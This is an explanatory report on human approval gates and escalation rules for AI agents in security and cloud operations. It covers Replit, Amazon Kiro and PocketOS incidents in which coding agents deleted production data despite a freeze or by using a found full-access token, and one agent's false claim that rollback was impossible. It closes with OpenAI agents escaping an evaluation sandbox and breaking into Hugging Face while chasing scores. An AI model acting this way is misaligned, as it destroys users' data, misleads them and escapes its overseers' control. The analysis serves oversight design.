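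Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed. They had based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so requirements that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got green check marks. In the invoice experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, perhaps because the ledger contained no verdict and all its statements were true. A ledger based on a monitor's incomplete records could well mislead people, as the check marks seem to have done.

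Reviewers also use shortcuts. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Other studies it cites found that people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An approval request with a tidy plan and several links might therefore gain trust even if nobody opened the links.

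Showing people an AI model's answer helps least when the answer is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's suggestions made people clearly more accurate on the 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the 76, where they most needed their own judgement. This difference didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An approval screen could apply this by having the reviewer state what report.csv contains before it displays the summary.

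Reviewers can also work hard at the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. For the invoice request, the decisive check is to open the attachment and look for individual invoices. A reviewer could read the whole log without doing this, so the button that opens the file should be beside the one that sends it.

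Hossain and colleagues propose a further experiment in which some summaries are deliberately wrong or incomplete. A company could test its own approvers in a similar way, as with the wrong recommendations in a control-room simulator. It could send them a test request with an attachment of raw rows, describe the attachment as totals in the summary, and count how many approvers open the file.

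## Approval queues in security and cloud operations: setting the deadline

Security analysts usually find an AI system's recommendations in a shared queue, where a request can wait hours before anyone opens it. Even a clear request is of little use if the analyst reads it after the attacker has finished. Companies therefore have to decide how long a request may wait, who takes over when the first approver is away, and what the system does if nobody answers.

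### From a phishing report to a pending action

Some security products now investigate alerts automatically and propose a remedy. Similar software for cloud systems reads error logs after an outage, looks for a likely cause and proposes a fix, such as restarting a server.

Microsoft Defender for Office 365 does this for company email. In an example from Microsoft, an employee receives a suspicious message and presses the Report button in Outlook.

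1. The report raises an alert and starts an investigation, in which the software follows a prepared series of checks.
2. The software examines where the message came from and whether it belongs to a known campaign. It groups similar messages into a "cluster" and looks for employees who clicked a malicious link.
3. If no action is necessary, it closes the case. This often happens with messages that employees report.
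4. If it finds a threat, it recommends actions such as "soft-deleting" the cluster, which takes the messages out of people's mailboxes but normally leaves recoverable copies for a time.
5. An analyst opens the request in the Action center, Microsoft's list of pending and completed actions, and approves or rejects it.

Suppose the software finds ten messages, and five more arrive before the analyst opens the request. She will see ten in one place and 15 in another. Microsoft's *Details and results of automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains that the first figure is the count during the investigation, while the second includes later messages. Her approval therefore seems to cover five messages that the software had not seen when it made its recommendation. Including them helps if the attacker is still sending messages, but it could do damage if the messages are really a customer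 newsletter. Microsoft warns that legitimate bulk mail often shares the features of an attack.

The analyst may also be looking at an outdated list of investigations. The list stopped refreshing automatically in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *AIR Investigation Experience Improvements*, so she has to reload the page to see updates.

The messages may still be there after she approves. Microsoft marks an investigation as "Remediated" when people have approved all its actions, even if an error stopped an action from running, so she has to open the details to find out.

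### Who may approve and who may undo

According to Microsoft, an analyst usually needs both membership in a suitable group, such as Security Administrator or Security Operator, and a role called Search and Purge to approve an email deletion. By default, only the Organization Management and Data Investigator groups have that role. A company could name a Security Operator as its night-time backup and discover during an attack that she can't approve email deletions.

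Microsoft's *The Action center* gives a stricter rule: the approver needs the Security Administrator role as well as Search and Purge. Companies on Microsoft's newer permission system can assign a single permission instead. Because the requirements vary this much, a company should have each approver answer a harmless test request before her first night on call.

Analysts can reverse many completed actions from the same Action center. Microsoft's list of reversible actions includes isolating a device, containing a user's account and quarantining a file. It doesn't include deleting email, so analysts need another way to restore a wrongly deleted message. People with a lesser role can approve a file quarantine, but only Security Administrators and Global Administrators can undo operations of this kind, so a backup approver working overnight might start an action that she isn't allowed to reverse.

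### Requests that expire after a week

Defender keeps a pending email action for at most one week. If nobody answers, the action doesn't run and the investigation ends with the status "Terminated By System". Microsoft uses the same status when an investigation stops because it involved too many actions, so a manager can't use a count of that status to learn how often her team failed to answer. Defender also records how long each investigation waited for approval, which is a better guide to missed approvals.

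A phishing email can do harm long before a week has passed, since an employee may click the link within minutes. Defender may also delay new investigations while actions await approval.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects computers, had a similar limit for companies that required approval. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a request expired after seven days and counted as rejected. Approval was required by default for companies that joined before 16 August 2020 and never divided their devices into groups. *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), by Everywan, which sells security monitoring, points out that some of these companies may have let proposed fixes expire for years because nobody was checking the queue.

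Microsoft has since reduced the role of approvals on computers. According to its *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), the separate investigations were to end in early September 2026, and the antivirus software would then detect and respond to threats automatically. The email investigations did not change.

A company can also let Defender delete malicious email without waiting for someone to approve each deletion. Microsoft's *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Similarity Clusters in AIR* describes this as automatic approval of every pending action that an investigation generates, so an administrator who turns it on gives a standing authorisation. The option is off by default, and Jeffrey Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, notes that clusters of more than 10,000 messages still need a person's approval.

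### How other systems treat silence

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes design advice for companies that build AI agents. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that they set a time limit for each approval, pass unanswered requests to a second reviewer or a manager, and default to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. It also recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, because an attacker could plant text that leads a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk.

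AWS's security and reliability guidance differ on which actions a person must approve. Under the security guidance, agents can read data freely, but even low-risk changes should have one reviewer. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which covers reliability, allows agents to make low-risk, reversible changes without approval, and medium-risk ones as long as the operator knows about them. An agent restarting a test server might therefore need a reviewer under the security guidance but not under the reliability guidance.

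Developers can use Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit to limit what agents do. In an example from the toolkit's tutorial *Approval Workflows*, reviewers have 300 seconds to answer, and the toolkit refuses the action if none of them does. Developers can instead set it to approve the action when nobody answers. Microsoft expects this to be rare, since an action that could safely run without review would not need an approval request.

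*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, by the log-search software company Elastic, describes an approval gate for a simulated outage. An online checkout fails because one server, checkout-worker-07, is using outdated stored prices. The workflow collects 30 minutes of error logs, has an AI agent look for the cause and opens a case. It then asks a person whether to clear the stored prices on that server. By default the request would wait forever, so the example limits the whole workflow to 30 minutes. That limit includes the agent's investigation, so the reviewer has somewhat less time. Elastic advises against treating an unanswered request as approved.

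HiveMQ, whose software connects factory equipment, chose the opposite default. According to its *Set Human Oversight*, an agent that gets no answer within five minutes carries out the action as if someone had approved it, unless the company using the software has chosen otherwise. HiveMQ recommends changing this setting to a refusal for high-impact actions.

| System | Time limit | If nobody answers |
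|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender, email actions | One week at most | The action doesn't run |
| AWS's security advice | The company chooses | Someone else gets the request, or the system falls back on a safe option, typically a block |
| Microsoft's toolkit | 300 seconds in the example | The system refuses the action |
| Elastic's example | 30 minutes for the whole workflow | The workflow should end without acting |
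| HiveMQ's built-in setting | Five minutes | The agent acts |

### The choices in an escalation rule

An escalation rule lists the people who may answer a request, in the order the system contacts them. The first approver should be someone who can judge the evidence and knows what the action would interrupt. For an office laptop, that may be the analyst on call, and for the server that takes customers' orders, a manager in the sales department.

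A backup approver helps only if she is likely to be available when the first approver isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 30% chance of missing a request during a short window. If their absences were unrelated, three people in a row would all miss only 2.7% of requests. But if all three depend on the same phone app and it fails, they will all miss the request. A telephone call to one of them would reduce that risk.

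Some actions need more than one approver. Microsoft's toolkit lets a company require a certain number of approvals from a larger group, such as two out of three. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of answering in time, independently of the others. The chance that two named people both answer in time is 81%, but the chance that at least two out of three do is 97%. Adding a third person can therefore make up for most of the delay that a second signature causes.

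The rule should also require a fresh check before a late approval takes effect. Elastic's example counts the checkout errors before requesting approval, but doesn't count them again before running the fix. If the server recovers while the request is waiting, the approved fix will still run. That hardly matters when the fix only clears some stored prices, but it could matter a great deal if the fix restores an older version of the whole system. A safer gate would repeat the original check, confirm that the target still exists and check whether a colleague has already acted. If the facts have changed, it should cancel the action or request approval again.

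Elastic counts errors as soon as the fix has run, but the count covers the previous five minutes, so nearly all the errors it finds would date from before the fix. Waiting five minutes before counting would be more useful.

### Counting back from the harm

The decision deadline should depend on how soon the damage becomes serious:

available decision time = time until serious harm − time to carry out the action − safety margin

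Suppose an attacker controls one server, and the security team estimates that he could reach the customer database in 30 minutes. Disconnecting the server takes three minutes. The team reserves another seven in case the attacker moves faster than estimated or the first attempt to disconnect the server fails. That leaves 20 minutes for approval, which the team divides among three approvers.

| Minutes after the request | What happens |
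|---|---|
| 0 | The on-call analyst gets the request |
| 8 | A second analyst gets it too |
| 14 | The incident manager gets it too |
| 20 | The deadline passes and the default on expiry applies |
| 23 | The server is off the network, if the default is to act |
| 30 | The attacker could reach the database |

The first analyst gets the longest turn because she will probably answer most requests. She can still approve after minute eight, so her reading isn't wasted if she has nearly finished. The manager has only six minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem. If an exercise shows that the manager needs ten, the team should contact her earlier. The team could also contact all three people at once and give each 20 minutes, but then every request would interrupt all three, and each might leave it to the others.

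The 30 minutes start when the request reaches the first analyst. If the team had instead counted from the first alert, and the software had spent five minutes investigating and two delivering the request, people would have had only 13 minutes to decide. If an attacker could reach the database in nine minutes, the same calculation would give minus one minute, leaving no time for a decision, and the company would have to authorise the disconnection in advance or give up some of its safety margin.

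Grid operators can calculate their time limits from the physics of a power line, but a security team has to guess what an attacker will do. A team with enough records of past incidents could set the deadline at the time that only the fastest tenth of attackers beat. An average would be a poor basis, because if attackers typically need 30 minutes, about half of them need less, and a slow answer does the most damage in those cases.

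### When refusal is the wrong default

Microsoft's toolkit and Elastic's example both treat an unanswered request as a refusal. This works for payments and deletions, but when the request is for containment, as with the mail server, the harm continues while the request waits.

In one of HiveMQ's own examples, an agent finds that a product has failed its quality checks and asks to stop the production line. After ten minutes without an answer, it drops the request, and the line carries on making what may be faulty goods. Letting the line run could be the right choice if the factory can scrap the goods cheaply and a restart takes a day, but it would be a bad one if the product were contaminated baby food.

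A company can compare the rules by estimating the average loss under each. In this example, with invented figures, an AI system recommends isolating a machine, and there is a 20% chance that the attack is real. A real attack costs €2,000 a minute until the machine is isolated, or €60,000 over its full 30 minutes if it never is. In eight cases out of ten, an analyst gives the correct answer after ten minutes. In the other two, nobody answers within 30 minutes. Isolation takes effect at once and costs €200 in lost work for an office laptop, or €15,000 in lost sales for the order server.

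| Rule | Average loss, laptop | Average loss, order server |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once and ask afterwards | €200 | €15,000 |
| Ask first; isolate after 20 minutes of silence | €4,872 | €10,200 |
| Ask first; leave the machine connected if nobody answers | €5,632 | €8,000 |

Isolating the laptop at once costs far less than asking first, whichever default is used. Changing the default from "leave connected" to "isolate" saves only €760, because most of the loss builds up during the ten minutes before an analyst replies.

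For the order server, it is right to follow the usual advice and refuse the action if nobody responds by the deadline. After 20 minutes, isolating the server can prevent only the last €20,000 of damage. With a 20% chance that the attack is real, isolation would prevent €4,000 of damage on average, much less than the €15,000 it costs to stop taking orders. As with disconnecting the mail server, acting without a response is worthwhile only if the probability of a real attack, *p*, times the loss that the action can still prevent at the deadline exceeds the cost of the action. That loss shrinks with every minute, so an action that was worth taking at the start may no longer be worth taking at the deadline.

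The case for acting at once grows stronger as the evidence of an attack improves. With these figures, immediate isolation is the cheapest rule for the order server when *p* exceeds 37.5%, and for the laptop when *p* exceeds about 0.7%, or roughly one real attack in 140 alarms. The calculation assumes that analysts never make mistakes. If they sometimes rejected a correct recommendation to isolate a laptop, asking first would cost even more.

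Elastic's objection to treating silence as approval is still partly right, because an analyst who slept through a request hasn't agreed to anything. The authority for an automatic isolation comes from whoever wrote the rule, and the log should name that person and the rule. Elastic wants every record to show who decided, but its sample message to colleagues puts the reviewer's optional notes after "Approved by", where the name should be.

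### Standing authorisation for containment

A company that accepts the laptop calculation should let its software isolate laptops first and notify the analyst immediately afterwards. Defender has a feature like this, called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from email, devices and user accounts. When those signals indicate an attack with enough confidence, it can isolate a computer or disable an account without human approval. The isolation is temporary, and the security team can end it early.

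Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, an international direct-selling company, in which two of Defender's detectors flagged a computer at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer and finished isolating it at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection. Under the 20-minute timetable above, the first analyst would still have had nearly six minutes left at that point before anyone contacted her backup.

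Microsoft chose this single case for its own marketing, and nobody can know how far the attack would have gone without the isolation. Malicious code had already run on the computer before it was isolated. But the timings show that software can isolate a computer in less time than an analyst might need to log in.

The isolation also ends automatically, to avoid disrupting the business for too long. This creates a second deadline, after which the computer reconnects even if nobody has decided whether it should. The alert sent to the analyst about the isolation should therefore include its end time.

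Many companies hire an outside firm to watch their systems and respond to attacks. Bitdefender, which sells such a service, has a list of pre-approved actions that includes disabling a user's account and forcing a password reset. Most are on by default, though many customers can ask for changes. Bitdefender's staff may also be able to run commands on a customer's computers remotely, and the customer can't turn this off. A customer might therefore give a broad standing authorisation by signing up, without anyone discussing which actions to allow.

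An attacker may also try to exploit automatic containment. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes a technique in which the attacker creates convincing signs of an attack so that the defence locks the company's own staff out of their systems. This weakens the laptop calculation, which treated each alarm as a separate event. Isolating one laptop costs €200 in lost work, but isolating 400 at once could close the office.

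Capping the number of isolations, as the earlier ransomware rule does with its limit of five laptops a night, reduces this risk. According to Microsoft, before the September 2026 changes Defender's device investigations could spread to other computers automatically, but needed approval to expand to ten or more. AWS advises companies to tie each standing authorisation to a specific command or resource, to make it easy to withdraw, and never to approve a whole type of operation without limits.

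Companies can exclude accounts and devices from Defender's automatic containment, but Microsoft advises against this because exclusions make the protection less effective. The order server in the example would be a reasonable exception while the evidence is weak, since a false alarm would cost €15,000. However, someone would then have to be available at any hour to answer requests about it.

### Testing the vendors' figures

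The case for automatic containment depends on how often the software is right. Microsoft claims at least 99% precision for Defender's containment actions, meaning that no more than one in 100 affects a machine or account that wasn't under attack. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses, and it relies partly on Microsoft's own experts to decide which alarms were real. A company with unusual software might see more false alarms than the average customer.

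When Microsoft made full automation the default for more customers in 2021, it said that some customers who required approvals had stayed at high risk because their requests waited so long. It also reported that customers with full automation had 40% more malware samples removed. This is weak evidence that automation caused the difference, because those customers may have had more malware to begin with, or better security teams. The count also leaves out any harmless files that the software removed by mistake.

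Independent measurements would be better evidence than either figure, and a company can make some of its own. Elastic suggests recording how often reviewers accept a recommendation, how long requests wait, how often the action solves the problem and how often someone has to reverse it. The acceptance rate is the least informative of these, because people also accept bad recommendations, as most testers of Anthropic's coding agent did when shown a dangerous command. A company could check whether analysts are exercising judgement by giving some cases to a second analyst without showing her the recommendation, and recording how often she reaches the same conclusion.

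Elastic warns against removing an approval gate after a handful of successful runs. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an action has run *n* times without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 30 correct isolations, as many as one in ten future isolations could be wrong. It would take about 300 correct isolations to support Microsoft's figure of 99%. A small company that isolates ten laptops a year would need 30 years to check that figure, so it has more reason to care about how quickly its staff can release a laptop isolated by mistake.

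## Replit and Amazon: production failures, recovery and new approval rules

An analyst can release a laptop within minutes if security software isolates it by mistake, but recovering a deleted production database may take days and requires a copy that the deletion didn't reach. AI coding agents deleted live company databases in two well-documented cases, in July 2025 and April 2026. Between those dates, Amazon had outages in which AI tools reportedly played a part, though the company disputes much of the reporting.

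### Eleven warnings and a deleted database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code.

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was not to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", in effect asking it to request approval before every change.

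On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned nothing.

Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then tried the rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, and recovered his data.

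### Why the warnings didn't stop the agent

The freeze existed only as text in Lemkin's conversation with the agent, and no approval gate enforced it. Repeating the warning may have made the agent more likely to comply, but it didn't change what the agent could access. SaaStr says Replit's design made a freeze impossible to enforce.

To enforce the freeze, Lemkin would have had to withdraw the agent's right to change the database and restore it himself afterwards. Replit's setup made this difficult because the app used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent needed to change it to do its ordinary work. Requiring Lemkin's approval for every change would have interrupted him constantly and risked approval fatigue. With separate databases, the agent can change test data freely and need approval only for changes to live data.

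### A false answer about recovery

After the deletion, Lemkin had to decide whether to start rebuilding the data or stop all work and try a rollback, and much of his information came from the agent that had caused the damage. Rebuilding made sense only if the data was gone for good, since a rollback would discard anything he added in the meantime. SaaStr says the agent's false answer about whether a rollback was possible nearly prevented the recovery.

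He could have checked the answer in Replit's introductory documentation, which, as quoted by The Stack, already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent didn't have access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated the answer. SaaStr calls the answer a lie and an attempt at concealment, but nothing in these accounts shows that the agent had the correct information, so it seems more likely that the agent made a plausible guess.

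The agent's confession is similarly doubtful. It wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this. A language model writes such an explanation afterward, from the conversation and whatever records it can see, so it may have little to do with why the model ran the commands. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim that it had deleted a database.

Whoever leads a recovery should therefore get the list of available copies from the backup system itself, or from the hosting company's staff. An agent can help search the documentation, but a person should open the page it cites before giving up on the data.

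### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also improved its restore function, made the agent search the documentation when users ask about recovery, and began work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

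According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and, for most apps, can only read a copy of it. But it can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a copy. It applies the changes only after the user approves.

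This is a real check, but it still depends on the user understanding what she approves. If she renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit deletes the column's data. Such platforms aim to attract users with no technical background, who may not see why the question matters.

### The Kiro interruption at AWS

Five months later, in mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, the Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises the report, which cited people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

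Amazon published a reply that confirms a disruption but disputes its cause and importance.

| | What Amazon says | What unnamed sources said |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | One service, Cost Explorer, failed in one of 39 regions; a spokesperson called the event brief | A system used by customers failed for 13 hours |
| What Kiro did | The reply doesn't describe Kiro's actions | It deleted and recreated the environment |
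| Access | Someone had misconfigured a role, a set of permissions | Kiro inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error widened them |
| Cause | User error, which could have happened with any tool or by hand | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening |
| Other AWS incidents | The claim of a second one is "entirely false" | There was a second one |

Amazon says the interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they use and spend. Its failure wouldn't have stopped customers' own websites or databases from running. Amazon also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. In its reply, Amazon didn't say how long the interruption lasted, so it neither confirmed nor corrected the figure of 13 hours.

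The sources give different accounts of the approval rules. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro typically needs two people to approve a change before it goes live. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had operator-level permissions and AWS didn't require peer review at the time. Both could be true if two approvals were customary but the engineer's permissions let Kiro proceed without them.

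In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure what it may do. If so, someone had probably turned the request off or approved the action, which supports Amazon's view that people made the decisive error.

Amazon is also right that a role with too many permissions is dangerous whoever uses it. A tired engineer or a faulty script could have deleted the same environment. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. If the sources are correct, the agent chose an extreme remedy that an experienced engineer would probably have rejected, and the misconfigured role let it proceed. Fixing the role makes sense even if Amazon is wrong about the cause, because it removes the danger either way.

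An engineer often has her permissions because her company trusts her judgement, but an agent that inherits them lacks that judgement. AWS could give the agent a separate role that lets it restart a server but not delete one, so the engineer would have to perform any deletion herself.

Amazon says it has introduced safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access". It doesn't explain whether a colleague must review each change or only the decision to grant access, or whether the rule differs for agents and people. A colleague reviewing the decision to grant access might have caught the misconfigured role before anyone used it, and one reviewing each change might have caught the deletion.

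### The disputed sign-off rule in Amazon's shops

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site, which a different part of the company runs, had several outages within a week. One left customers unable to check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times then reported on emails and a briefing note for a weekly meeting led by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology.

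According to Rogelberg's (2026) summary of that report in *‘Proceed with caution’*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any change they made with AI assistance. Amazon told her that it had no such requirement, and repeated in a later correction that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from leaked documents, which Amazon contradicts.

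*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of the briefing note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting. The deletion doesn't show which version was right, because Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or someone may have noticed that the first draft was wrong.

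Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". That last claim is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own description, since the advice came from an AI tool. Its stronger point is that an engineer who read the outdated wiki herself might have made the same mistake, and that better limits would have contained the damage either way.

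The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a broader measure, a temporary set of rules for about 335 of the retail systems that matter most to customers, including ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. These details also come from internal documents. They are compatible with Amazon's denial because the rules apply to everyone who changes these systems, not only to people who use AI.

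### Would a second approver have helped?

Requiring two people to approve the deletion would have made little difference in Lemkin's case, because the agent didn't wait for anyone's approval. If the system had paused the deletion for his approval and shown him that it would remove 1,206 live records, he would almost certainly have refused it himself.

At AWS, a colleague could probably have stopped the deletion, provided that the system enforced the review and the request specified what Kiro planned to delete. If the request described the action only as "fix the configuration fault", a second reviewer might have approved it too. The engineer also had to lack permission to skip reviews, because an agent that inherited that permission could skip the second review as well as the first.

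It is less clear whether review would have prevented the retail incident. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was outdated, but a reviewer who checked the change against the same page would have found that it matched. The reported sign-off rule might not have applied, because the engineer followed an AI tool's advice and the finished change might not have shown that AI had played a part.

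A second reviewer may catch fewer faults if she relies on the same sources as the first. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the first reviewer misses 30 of every 100 faulty changes. An equally good second reviewer working independently would miss 30% of those, so nine would get through. If both rely on the same outdated page, the second might miss 80% of those 30, and 24 would get through. A company gets much more from the second review if it asks for a different kind of check, such as a test on a copy of the system.

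Requiring a second review can be expensive. If engineers make ten changes a week to each of 335 systems, and each second review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take about 838 hours a week, or the full-time work of 21 people. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $84,000 a week, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 million outage every 12 weeks. This leaves out the cost of delaying changes, which may well be higher. Urgent repairs need a faster route, perhaps with one approver at the time and a second review the next morning.

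Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon, points out that peer review requires the people the company has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg. Many of the first 14,000 were middle managers, so the total doesn't show how many qualified reviewers the company lost. The remaining engineers will still have to fit the reviews into their other work.

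Some tasks don't need a second person's approval every time. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use agents for planning and leave critical steps, such as updating a database, to a script that always does the same thing. The script can save the original state first, so that someone can restore it. Two engineers could then review the script once instead of every time it runs.

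### A database deleted along with its backups

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It did this with a single command to Railway, which hosted both. PocketOS's founder describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

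Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave full control of the user's Railway account, and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's API, the connection through which other programs control the service. Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious.

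Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API deleted databases immediately. Like the gate on the mail server's network connection, this safeguard covered only one route. Requiring two approvers on the website wouldn't have helped PocketOS either, because the agent never used the website.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's criticism that the backups were on the same volume, or storage unit, as the live data. In Abdelwahab's slightly different account, the command made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore them, and its staff started rebuilding records by hand.

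Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as fires or hardware failures. It recovered the database, apparently in full, and Crane announced this on 27 April. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data. So PocketOS, like Lemkin, was wrongly told that its data was gone, this time by the hosting company.

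Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those through the API, and delays deleting the backups too. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks until 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours later, the delay has already expired. Replit allows seven days when a user removes a production database. Neither delay protects against an agent that fills a database with wrong values.

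Backups are protected from an agent only if it can't find any credentials that would let it delete or overwrite them. This usually means keeping them in a separate account with a different password, which is not stored on the computer where the agent works. Some storage services can also block all deletions for a fixed period, even by an administrator. A live copy that mirrors every change doesn't count as a backup, because it will mirror deletions too.

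A company also needs to know that it can use its backups. It could restore one to a spare server every month, time the process and count the records. If PocketOS had done this, it might have learned in advance that it depended on Railway's staff to recover from this kind of deletion.

### Who decides what during recovery

Recovering from a deletion takes several decisions, and the person who can carry out a step may not be the right person to approve it.

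| Decision | Who might approve it | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Anyone working on the system | Which access the agent still has |
| Preserve evidence | The engineer leading the response | Which records the recovery will erase |
| Choose a restore point | The engineer who runs the database | Which copies exist and when the data was last correct |
| Accept data loss | The manager whose customers it affects | What happened after the restore point |
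| Restore access | The service's owner for customers, and the security team for the agent | Whether the data is sound, and whether the agent could cause the same damage again |

Stopping the agent shouldn't require anyone else's approval, because a mistaken stop does little harm and waiting can make the damage worse. Someone also has to cancel the agent's access tokens, including any it may have found on its own, because the Replit case showed that telling it to stop isn't enough.

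A quick recovery can destroy evidence of what the agent did. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback discards the conversation with the agent along with later edits and database changes. Lemkin had posted screenshots, but a company would want to save the whole conversation and the list of commands before rolling back. Copying them may take ten minutes, which is a reasonable delay unless the outage is putting someone in danger.

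The newest backup isn't always the best one to restore. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had complained of overwritten code and made-up data before the deletion. A backup made just before the deletion might therefore have contained earlier mistakes. Suppose a rental company takes 20 bookings an hour. An agent starts recording wrong prices at 11:00 and deletes the database at 14:00. The company has backups from 10:00 and 13:30.

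| Restore point | Bookings lost | Bookings that may have wrong prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 80 | 0 |
| 13:30 | 10 | 50 |

The engineer can produce these figures, but the head of bookings is better placed to choose. She knows whether staff could re-create the 80 bookings from confirmation emails, and whether customers would be more upset by a corrected price or by arriving to find no car. She would also have to explain the loss to them.

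The decision gets harder if the company isn't sure which copies exist. PocketOS began rebuilding by hand because it believed it had no usable recent backup. When Railway recovered the original database, any bookings that customers had made or staff had re-entered in the meantime would have needed merging with it. A company in this position should keep the rebuilt records separate until its host has confirmed in writing that recovery is impossible.

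Customers can usually return once the service's owner has checked the restored data, but someone must decide separately whether to restore the agent's access. If PocketOS had restored its database but left the same token on the same computer, the agent could have deleted the database again.

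## OpenAI's cyber evaluation: the decision to stop or continue

Restoring agents' access too early caused a much larger problem at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Its AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to score better.

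OpenAI staff received warnings about what the agents were doing, but no requests to approve it. After each warning, somebody had to decide whether to continue the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account of those decisions.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

| Date | What someone at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
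| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | The report doesn't say |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in on a shared server | They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
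| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the server and closed the known holes | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the break-in at Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the runs that day |
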